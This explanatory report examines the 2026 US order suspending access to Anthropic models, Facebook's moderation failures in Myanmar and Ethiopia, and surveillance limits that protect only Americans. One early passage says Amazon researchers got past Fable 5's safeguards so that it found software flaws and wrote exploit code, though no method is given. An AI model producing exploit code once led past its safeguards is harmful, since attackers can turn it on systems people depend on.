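Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the US government's directive to suspend access to two of its models, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Its other models kept working.

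The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it.

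Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of other countries' AI institutes, had done that work. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre could have held both views, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a government won't accept.

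On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

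Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

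### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert cited by Dawn said the department had never used it before. The second comes from a regulation that lets BIS privately inform a company that it needs a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Officials often send these "is informed" letters to companies that sell chipmaking equipment, but the letters usually name particular customers in China.

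Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and to providing access to them. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which somebody could copy and take abroad. Lutnick's letter covered the model itself and treated answering a foreigner's prompt as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

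Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a concern about military intelligence in specific countries to restrict every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. The law firm accepted that the concern had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but objected that the order went further than the concern justified. A risk that Russian intelligence might obtain Mythos 5 is a reason to keep it from Russia, and perhaps from customers who might pass it on, but it does not explain why a Danish hospital needed a licence.

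For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer there, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this applies to a chatbot, because the user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a method called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out its source code.

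No court settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of the order are partly advocacy.

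### What the order assumed about foreign defenders

The order treated every foreign user as a possible route to a hostile intelligence service and did not account for what foreigners might do to stop attacks. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the bodies that lost access without notice.

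Suppose giving Mythos 5 to foreign defenders prevents 50 units of harm abroad and 10 in the United States, but the risk of a leak through them adds 20 units of expected harm, all in the United States. An official who counts only harm to Americans would find a net loss of 10 and refuse access, while one who counts harm to everyone would find a net benefit of 40 and approve it. These numbers are invented, and the government may have thought a leak far more dangerous. But even an official who cares only about Americans should count the 10 units of harm prevented in the United States, because when a Dutch engineer fixes a flaw in a web browser, the fix also protects American hospitals that use it.

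The danger that prompted the order also gave little reason to cut off foreign partners from Mythos 5. The Amazon researchers had got around safeguards on Fable 5, whereas the partners who had Mythos 5 did not need to trick it into finding flaws. Checking nationality was also easier for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had only a small number of known partners to check, compared with hundreds of millions of users of the public Fable 5. Lutnick could have attached a list of approved foreign defenders to the first letter, as he did for American organisations in the second.

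That second letter makes it unlikely that officials saw nationality itself as the danger. From 26 June, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a French one. The American list did nothing to protect a French hospital in the meantime, though the government may have had good reasons to start with organisations it could supervise. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other domestic and international partners.

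Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so the order cut off Americans as well, which gave American companies their own reasons to press for its removal. If Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality, Americans could have kept both models, and the pressure to restore them abroad would probably have been weaker. Better identity checks would make future orders less disruptive in the United States and so easier to maintain against everyone else.

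Nobody has shown how many attacks the shutdown caused or prevented. It lasted 18 days, and defenders could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. If those models could do what alarmed the government, as Anthropic found, then neither defenders nor attackers lost much on such tasks. The larger loss would have been in work that only Mythos 5 could do.

### Reactions and later policy

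Two days after the order, 54 security professionals asked the government to lift it and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), they argued that other models could already find insecure code, and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. More than 170 people had signed their letter by 19 June, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The signatories also warned that the order put America's lead in AI at risk. This appeal to American interests was perhaps more likely to persuade Lutnick than an argument about hospitals abroad.

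Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House said there was "zero chance" of one. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models at that week's G7 summit in France. Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports calls for European AI from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch".

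The legal scholar Théodore Christakis disputes that label in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). He argues that the order may have answered a real security concern or may have been disproportionate, but was not a deliberate attempt to switch off Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the order affected Americans too. But the motive makes little difference to how far a defender in Lisbon can rely on the model, because the government was able to cut off Europe in an afternoon and refused when an ally asked for relief.

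Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and criteria behind the order. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026) also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 statute. It did not ask about the effect on people abroad. In July, Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. An ordinary application to sell chips to one Brazilian hospital can therefore get more scrutiny inside the government than an order that cuts off access worldwide.

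The November chip rule left open how the government will treat models. It removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights. It regulates remote use of chips by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, so it does not rely on the claim that answering a prompt is an export. The June letters set no criteria for when Lutnick might reimpose controls on Anthropic and gave the company no right to a hearing or appeal.

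The government may not need another such letter to delay foreigners' access. On 26 June, the day the American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release. A security team in Nairobi could therefore wait weeks for the next model without there being any export order for anyone to challenge.

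## Facebook in Myanmar: harm that monitoring missed

Companies cannot find every danger before releasing a system, so they also monitor it once people are using it. Facebook's record in Myanmar shows how monitoring can fail people abroad. Its AI there, unlike a chatbot, predicted which posts would hold each user's attention, ranked them accordingly, and searched for posts that broke the company's rules. Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, ran this software from outside Myanmar.

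### Growth, warnings and the campaign of 2017

In 2012, only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The next year the government let foreign phone companies compete with the state one, and the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. The former head of Telenor Myanmar, one of these companies, said this was entirely the company's own idea. Facebook had 7.3 million active users in the country by 2015 and 18 million by 2018, and many of them used no other site.

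People who knew Myanmar saw the danger early. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker who was studying online hatred from the previous year's riots, met a Facebook vice president in California. He put her in touch with colleagues, but she said none of them could deal with the problem. In July 2014 a false rumour spread on Facebook and elsewhere that a Muslim man in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist woman. Two men died in the riots that followed, and the government briefly blocked Facebook. In 2015 the researcher Matt Schissler and the entrepreneur David Madden each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters about how people in Myanmar were using the site against Muslims. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) documents that by 2017 activists had explicitly warned the company that it risked contributing to genocide.

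The people most at risk were the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim group in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The authorities treat them as immigrants and have left most of them stateless. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 people. Within hours the army and its helpers began attacking Rohingya villages. They killed and raped villagers and destroyed all or part of at least 392 settlements. Within a year, nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018). The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Myanmar refused to let its members in, so they relied on 875 interviews with victims and witnesses, satellite images, and documents and videos they authenticated.

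The army was also running a covert campaign on Facebook. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, traced 43 pages to one network with clear ties to the military. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes published the same material within minutes of each other. Between July and December 2017 they carried thousands of hateful posts. Facebook removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the killing began. The investigators started from pages that Facebook had already caught, so they could not show how many it had missed, but it had certainly missed some. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes another network, which Facebook attributed to members of the police and did not take down until April 2020.

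Many of the victims did not use Facebook. About a third of Myanmar's population used it at the start of 2018, and the share was probably lower among the Rohingya, who were poor and could not travel freely. Nobody counted how many of the dead had accounts, but the dead included young children. Some Rohingya did use Facebook and tried to report posts about them.

### Why Facebook found so little

Facebook never had to decide whether to enter Myanmar. It had no office or staff there, but people signed up to a service that was already available, and phone companies did much to spread it. No launch date therefore prompted anyone to assess the danger. The company could instead have carried out an assessment when its users in Myanmar passed a set number, such as one million. Amnesty International found that Facebook did no adequate human rights due diligence before the 2017 attacks. The assessment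 that the company eventually commissioned began in May 2018.

The company also had very few people who could read what its users wrote. The figures up to June 2018 come from Reuters, which interviewed more than half a dozen former reviewers and saw messages from Facebook employees. The last figure is Facebook's own, from a policy manager's post, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018).

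| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | | |
| Early 2015 | 2 | | |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | About 1.8 million |
| 2016 and 2017 | Not public | | |
| June 2018 | About 60, plus a few in Dublin | 18 million | About 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | About 20 million | About 200,000 |

The most important figure is how many Burmese speakers were reviewing posts while the army was attacking the Rohingya, and Facebook has never disclosed it.

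Reviewers did not search for hate speech themselves but worked through a queue, mostly of posts that users had reported. Former reviewers said they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day. At 1,000 each, the four reviewers in 2015 could have read 4,000 reports a day. If one user in a thousand had reported one post each day, the reviewers would have received 7,300. Some posts from Myanmar went to English speakers in Manila, one of whom told Reuters that they would answer, "I don't know the language."

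Software could not make up for the lack of people. Most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in a font called Zawgyi, which encodes letters differently from Unicode, the standard the rest of the world uses. This made it harder for Facebook's software to recognise slurs. In 2018 its translation tool translated a post urging readers to kill every Muslim they saw as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but a company official conceded that its systems struggled with Burmese script too.

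Facebook's own figures made detection look better than it was. Warofka reported that the company took action on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, and had found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% in late 2017. These percentages cannot be used as q in the counting model because they leave out the hate speech Facebook never found. According to an internal document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. If the same was true in Myanmar, there would have been about 3.2 million hateful posts and comments in the quarter, and Facebook's software would have found 1.3% of them.

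Users' reports often had no effect. The reporting tools were at first in English, which most people in Myanmar did not speak. In one case, activists complained for six weeks about a photograph of an aid worker under a comment calling the person a traitor to the nation. An employee finally explained that Facebook had rejected the complaint because the user had reported the photograph and not the comment. UN investigators also repeatedly reported a post about a human rights defender that had drawn calls for the person's death, and they described Facebook's response as slow and ineffective.

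A Rohingya farmer without an account could not even report a post, because the reporting button was inside Facebook, and would probably not have seen the post anyway. In practice, non-users depended on activists who knew somebody at the company, and so did Facebook. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2018 that its systems had caught inflammatory messages the previous September, six groups from Myanmar replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

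Facebook's ranking software made each harmful post that monitoring missed more dangerous. Facebook earns more from advertising when people stay longer, so the software favoured posts that provoked a reaction, and hateful posts often did. Amnesty International describes a campaign that persuaded Facebook to create peace-themed stickers that users could put on hateful posts. According to an activist who promoted the campaign, the software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people. This is one person's account, but it fits a later internal memo, from December 2019, in which Facebook staff accepted that the company would never remove everything harmful and argued that it could at least stop giving such material "unnatural distribution".

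### The misinformation budget

Facebook could have afforded more reviewers, since it made a profit of $15.9 billion in 2017. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed thousands of internal documents, known as the Facebook Papers. The New York Times reported that October that, according to one of them, 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. North America had about 10% of Facebook's daily users, so on those figures the company spent roughly 60 times as much per user on this work in the United States as elsewhere.

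A Facebook spokesman objected that the figures were incomplete because they left out the outside fact-checkers the company pays, most of whom work in other countries. If Facebook spent the same amount again on fact-checkers, with 80% of it abroad, the American share would fall from 87% to about 54%, and spending per user would be about 10 times as high in the United States as elsewhere. The company never published the numbers needed to calculate the actual split. The document also covered only misinformation, so it doesn't show how Facebook divided its spending on hate speech.

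How much an advertiser will pay to reach someone in Ohio has no bearing on how likely a rumour is to get someone killed in Rakhine, though a business might reasonably say that it spends where it earns. A budget that follows revenue does damage without anyone deciding that foreigners matter less, because it lowers q, so the people who would have to weigh the harm never learn of it.

### Linked to the harm, or contributing to it

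The two fullest assessments of Facebook's responsibility reached opposite conclusions. Facebook paid for the first, BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR, a non-profit that advises companies, interviewed Facebook's staff, consulted about 60 people, and visited Myanmar twice, once to join discussions that Facebook had arranged. Facebook commented on the draft, but BSR kept control of the text.

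BSR found that people were using Facebook to incite violence, and that activists had been raising concerns since 2012. But it concluded that the company did not "cause or contribute to" the risks from hate speech, and was only linked to them through posts that broke its rules. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to an abuse should help to put it right, while one that is only linked to it should use its influence to prevent more. If BSR was right, Facebook owed the Rohingya better moderation but no compensation.

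Facebook did not write the posts, as BSR said, but it chose which ones to show people, through a news feed that BSR itself described as "algorithmically ranked". BSR also advised Facebook to research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, so it cleared the company of contributing to the harm before anyone had done the research that could have shown that it did.

The assessment also left people who didn't use Facebook out of its estimate of how many could be hurt by hate speech and incitement. BSR defined the people whose rights were at stake broadly enough to include anyone the company might affect, but it based the estimate on Facebook's 20 million users and said that the risks affected only "a subset" of them. That excluded people such as a Rohingya family without a phone, even though incitement could get them killed.

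Warofka, a Facebook manager, said the assessment concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018, and news outlets reported this as an admission of fault. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018) objected that the findings differed from this account. The criticism is fair, since the clearest admission came from Warofka rather than from the assessment.

Amnesty International used the Facebook Papers to argue that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its software actively promoted hatred. The documents are good evidence of how the software worked and what the company knew. In 2016, before the attacks, Meta's researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. But several of the most damaging documents date from 2019, and many describe Facebook in general. They do not show what was in people's feeds in Rakhine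 in August 2017. Meta could have helped fill that gap, but it declined to tell Amnesty what it had done before 2017 to stop its software from spreading such hatred, citing pending lawsuits.

Facebook itself ranked the posts users saw, so "linked" understates its part in spreading the hatred. Its part in the killing is much harder to establish.

### How far Facebook changed events

Myanmar's rulers were persecuting the Rohingya long before Facebook existed. In the 1960s the military government began to define citizenship by membership of certain "national races", which excluded the Rohingya. The authorities drove out large numbers of them in the 1970s and 1990s. In 2012, when almost nobody in the country was online, violence in Rakhine displaced more than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya. Politicians, monks and officials had prepared it with pamphlets, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops.

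The army also did not need Facebook to plan the 2017 campaign. In early August, weeks before the attacks it cited as the reason for the campaign, it flew two light infantry divisions into Rakhine and armed local men. It had used the same methods there on a smaller scale the previous October, when 87,000 people fled. The UN Human Rights Council's mission attributed almost all the sexual violence to soldiers and concluded that the army had organised the civilians who joined in. The soldiers were acting under orders, so the army's own decisions explain the timing of the campaign and most of the violence.

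Facebook may have had more effect on everyone else. Most of the Rohingya and ethnic Rakhine the mission interviewed said the two groups had got on well before 2012. Hatred on Facebook may have made some neighbours more willing to take part in the violence or ignore it. It may also have made the campaign popular elsewhere in the country, which would have made it less politically damaging to the generals. The mission noted that the army gained support from the Buddhist majority during the crisis.

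None of the inquiries measured these effects. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN mission, said social media had played a "determining role", according to Time. In its final report five months later, the mission more cautiously called the role "significant" and asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. BSR wrote that the relationship was "not fully understood".

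Researchers have estimated such effects elsewhere. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with good and poor reception of a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsis, and attributed about a tenth of participation in the 1994 genocide to its broadcasts. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees rose on German Facebook pages, attacks rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily, and that the link weakened during internet outages. These studies make it plausible that Facebook increased the violence in Myanmar, but we cannot use them to estimate by how much, because an army led the campaign there. A similar study in Myanmar would need village-level records of phone coverage and Facebook use, and would still miss any effect on the generals' decisions.

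If Facebook's ranking accounted for even 1% of 10,000 deaths, that would be 100 people, twice the number in California's definition of a catastrophe. The true share might be zero, if the generals would have done exactly the same without it. Whatever the share, an assessor in 2015 needed to know only that violence was likely, that people were already using the platform to encourage it, and that Facebook had four people who could read Burmese.

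Facebook also did some good in Myanmar. BSR heard that it exposed millions of people to ideas about democracy and human rights, helped them get public services fixed, and was activists' main tool for organising peaceful protests. An assessment would have been wrong to leave these benefits out. They are a good argument against keeping Facebook out of Myanmar altogether, but a poor one against hiring reviewers or changing how Facebook ranked posts.

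### Ethiopia

Facebook had already promised to do better when war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. The Facebook Papers showed that its staff had rated Ethiopia among the countries at greatest risk and were still warning that the company was doing too little about incitement there. Haugen told the British Parliament in October 2021 that Facebook's safety systems covered only two of Ethiopia's six main languages.

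The company replied the next month that it could review posts in four Ethiopian languages. It said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in the country between May and October, and had found 98% of them before anyone reported them. As in Myanmar, that percentage left out any hate speech the company hadn't acted on. In October 2021, the last month of that period, Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, of corruption and of helping Tigrayan forces, and published his photograph. His son reported the posts. Gunmen shot Meareg outside his home on 3 November. His son is among those suing Meta in Kenya.

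No one can prove that the gunmen acted because of the posts. But the case shows that a platform can have a very high detection figure and still leave up a post that names a man during an ethnic war. In Ethiopia, Facebook repeated the mistake of expanding its safeguards after the fighting began, although this time its own staff had identified the danger.

### Which changes lasted

In 2018, Facebook banned 20 military individuals and organisations in Myanmar, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. It also began to remove false rumours that might lead to imminent violence and to limit the spread of some posts while staff reviewed them. It kept copies of what it took down, and later gave some of this material to UN investigators. After Min Aung Hlaing seized power in 2021, Facebook banned the armed forces altogether. K4DM's *Deadly Posts* (2025) describes how the military's supporters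 then exploited weak moderation to stay online, publishing opponents' personal details and encouraging people to arrest or kill them.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes". Meta's software would concentrate on illegal content and the most serious violations, and would search less for other kinds. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Meta's worldwide figures before and after:

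| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts and comments removed | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share that Meta found first | 95% | 66–74% |
| Violent posts and comments removed | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share that Meta found first | 98% | 71–81% |

These figures imply that removals prompted by user reports did not fall. For hateful content, they rose from about 0.6 million to between 0.65 and 0.85 million. The whole decline in removals came from content that Meta used to find itself. Some of that was presumably harmless material that its software had removed by mistake, and Zuckerberg gave such mistakes as his reason for the change. But searching before anyone complains is the part of moderation that protects people who cannot complain, so non-users had the most to lose.

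Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar also tested Facebook's moderation in Myanmar. Its researchers found 232 posts that they judged serious enough to restrict under human rights law, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. A month later, 132 had disappeared. The researchers then reported the other 100 through ordinary accounts. Facebook removed 3, rejected 89 reports and never answered 8. It removed another 13 on appeal, which left 84 posts online, or 36% of the sample.

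This is much better than the record of 2017, though the comparison is rough. The researchers found the posts by searching, so the sample does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar. They could not tell whether Facebook or the author had deleted the first 132. They also reported the most dangerous posts at once and left them out of the results. The reporting system still did very little. Most rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most rejections of appeals came exactly 156 hours after the appeal. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook's system may have closed cases automatically at a deadline without anyone assessing them, but could not confirm it.

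Only about 1% of the posts in the sample called for immediate violence. Most mocked people's identity or treated a whole group as criminals. Software that mainly detects explicit threats will miss such posts, and a reviewer who does not know Myanmar may see little wrong with them.

Better technology alone may not solve this, because a stronger model will not help if the company that owns it has decided to search less for harmful posts. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Farhana Shahid, Mona Elswah and Aditya Vashistha interviewed 22 specialists in detecting harmful posts in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The specialists lacked data, partly because platforms would not share users' posts, and said that companies invested little in languages that brought in little revenue. They also found that methods designed for English worked poorly on complicated word forms and on posts that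 mix languages in one sentence. Interviews cannot measure error rates, and language models have improved since.

Meta published figures for Myanmar in 2018. By 2026 it reported only worldwide enforcement totals, so nobody outside the company could tell whether moderation in Myanmar had fallen as much as the global total.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbots reach foreign markets much as Facebook reached Myanmar. People may start using a chatbot in Burmese or Amharic the day it goes online, even if the developer has hired no one who reads either language. As with Facebook, there is no set time when the company must ask what could go wrong in those markets. The company could require a check whenever use in a language passes a certain level, and measure how well its filters work in that language before then.

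In other ways a chatbot poses less of this kind of danger. Each answer goes to one person, and no ranking system pushes it to thousands of others, so somebody has to post a rumour elsewhere before it can start a riot. The developer can also make the model refuse to write the rumour, whereas Facebook could act only after a user had written one.

However, an AI developer is more directly responsible for what its system produces than Facebook was for its users' posts. BSR could argue that Facebook was only linked to hatred that other people had written. When a chatbot writes a false accusation in Burmese against a minority, its developer cannot say that a user wrote it, though a user may have asked for it.

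Outsiders are also far less likely to notice harm from a chatbot. Reuters and researchers at Berkeley found more than 1,000 hateful posts in Myanmar because anyone could look for them, and Human Rights Myanmar could check whether 232 posts were still there. Nobody outside the company can search other people's conversations with a chatbot. Researchers can enter their own requests, but this shows only what a model might do, not what it has done. Julie Yukari learned about her altered pictures because Grok published them on a social network. If the same users had made them in a private app and passed them around, she might never have known that the pictures existed, or which company's system to complain about.

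Opening private chats to researchers would solve this but sacrifice too much privacy, particularly in a country where the police might ask for the same access. A developer can instead search its own records and publish totals for each country and language, including how many harmful answers a sample check found that its filters had missed. Facebook's 63% and 98% figures did not account for what its filters missed. A developer can also accept complaints from people without accounts, in their own language, and pay local organisations to pass them on. Groups in Myanmar did that work for Facebook for years, and told BSR that they did not have the resources to continue.

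## Surveillance limits that protect only citizens

Governments search private messages, and AI lets them read far more of what they collect. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic and its replacement, OpenAI, both published limits on surveillance that protected Americans but almost no one else.

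### The contract dispute of 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy that applied to them allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

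Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). It said the company supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Amodei noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine those scattered details into a picture of anyone's life.

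The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own deal on 28 February. After critics objected that it still left room for surveillance of Americans, the two sides agreed on extra wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that they had not yet formally signed it.

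OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives a new clause under which the department may not "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including with personal data that the department buys. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which does most of America's electronic spying.

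Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that this decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. By then the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

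On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, so they cannot settle what it owes people abroad, whoever wins. Even the ACLU and CDT, civil liberties groups that backed Anthropic, wrote about domestic surveillance in their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), which was natural enough in an American court.

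### Whom American law protects

American law makes much the same distinction. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people" against unreasonable searches. In a case decided by the Supreme Court in 1990, American agents had searched the houses of Rene Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican, in Mexico without a warrant. The Court held that the amendment did not cover the search, because he had no voluntary attachment to the United States and the houses were abroad.

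Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the country. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets, who numbered more than 250,000 in 2023. A target need not be a suspected spy or terrorist. Under the Act, information about a foreign power or territory can count as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" American foreign affairs, but information that concerns a US person must be "necessary to" those affairs.

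A US person is mainly a citizen or a permanent resident, so someone can live in the United States without being one. For example, Section 702 does not allow the government to target a Brazilian nurse while she is working in Ohio on a temporary visa, and the Fourth Amendment probably protects her. But she is neither a US person nor a US national, so OpenAI's clause does not cover her. Anthropic's refusal of "mass domestic surveillance" might cover her, because it depends on where the surveillance happens, but a ban on surveillance of "Americans" might not.

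Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most collection abroad that falls outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. No court approves this collection. Agencies can use the order to collect in bulk, taking a whole stream of communications without first choosing targets.

Foreigners' main protection from American surveillance is Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. It came after the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because American law gave Europeans too little protection from surveillance. Under the order, agencies may intercept communications only when this is necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it. They must consider everyone's privacy "regardless of their nationality or wherever they might reside" and prefer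 targeted collection to bulk collection. They may not spy to suppress dissent.

The order also created a review court for complaints, but only for people from countries that the United States designates, starting with the members of the European Union and a few other European countries. Even a successful complainant never learns whether anyone spied on them.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Position in 2026 |
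|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Americans, and most people inside the United States | In force |
| Section 702 | Its ban on targeting protects US persons and anyone in the United States | Due to lapse on 12 June after Congress failed to extend it |
| Executive Order 12333 | Mainly US persons | In force |
| Executive Order 14086 | Everyone, though few foreigners can complain | Still in force in March |

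CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted disagreement about what a lapse would mean in practice. Existing court approvals can remain valid until they expire, perhaps months later. A lapse would remove a power to compel American companies, but it would not give foreigners a right to privacy. Agencies could still collect abroad under Executive Order 12333 with no court involved.

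The Biden order is fragile because any president can revoke it. Kristina Irion, a data law specialist at the University of Amsterdam, questions how much protection it offers under the current administration (*AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion, 2026). One reason for doubt is that in January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the independent board that the order relies on to review compliance, leaving it without a quorum.

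### Whether the right to privacy crosses borders

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, might protect people whom American law leaves out, because it forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy or correspondence. But a state owes the Covenant's rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads the "and" literally and requires a person to meet both conditions, which excludes a Kenyan in Nairobi.

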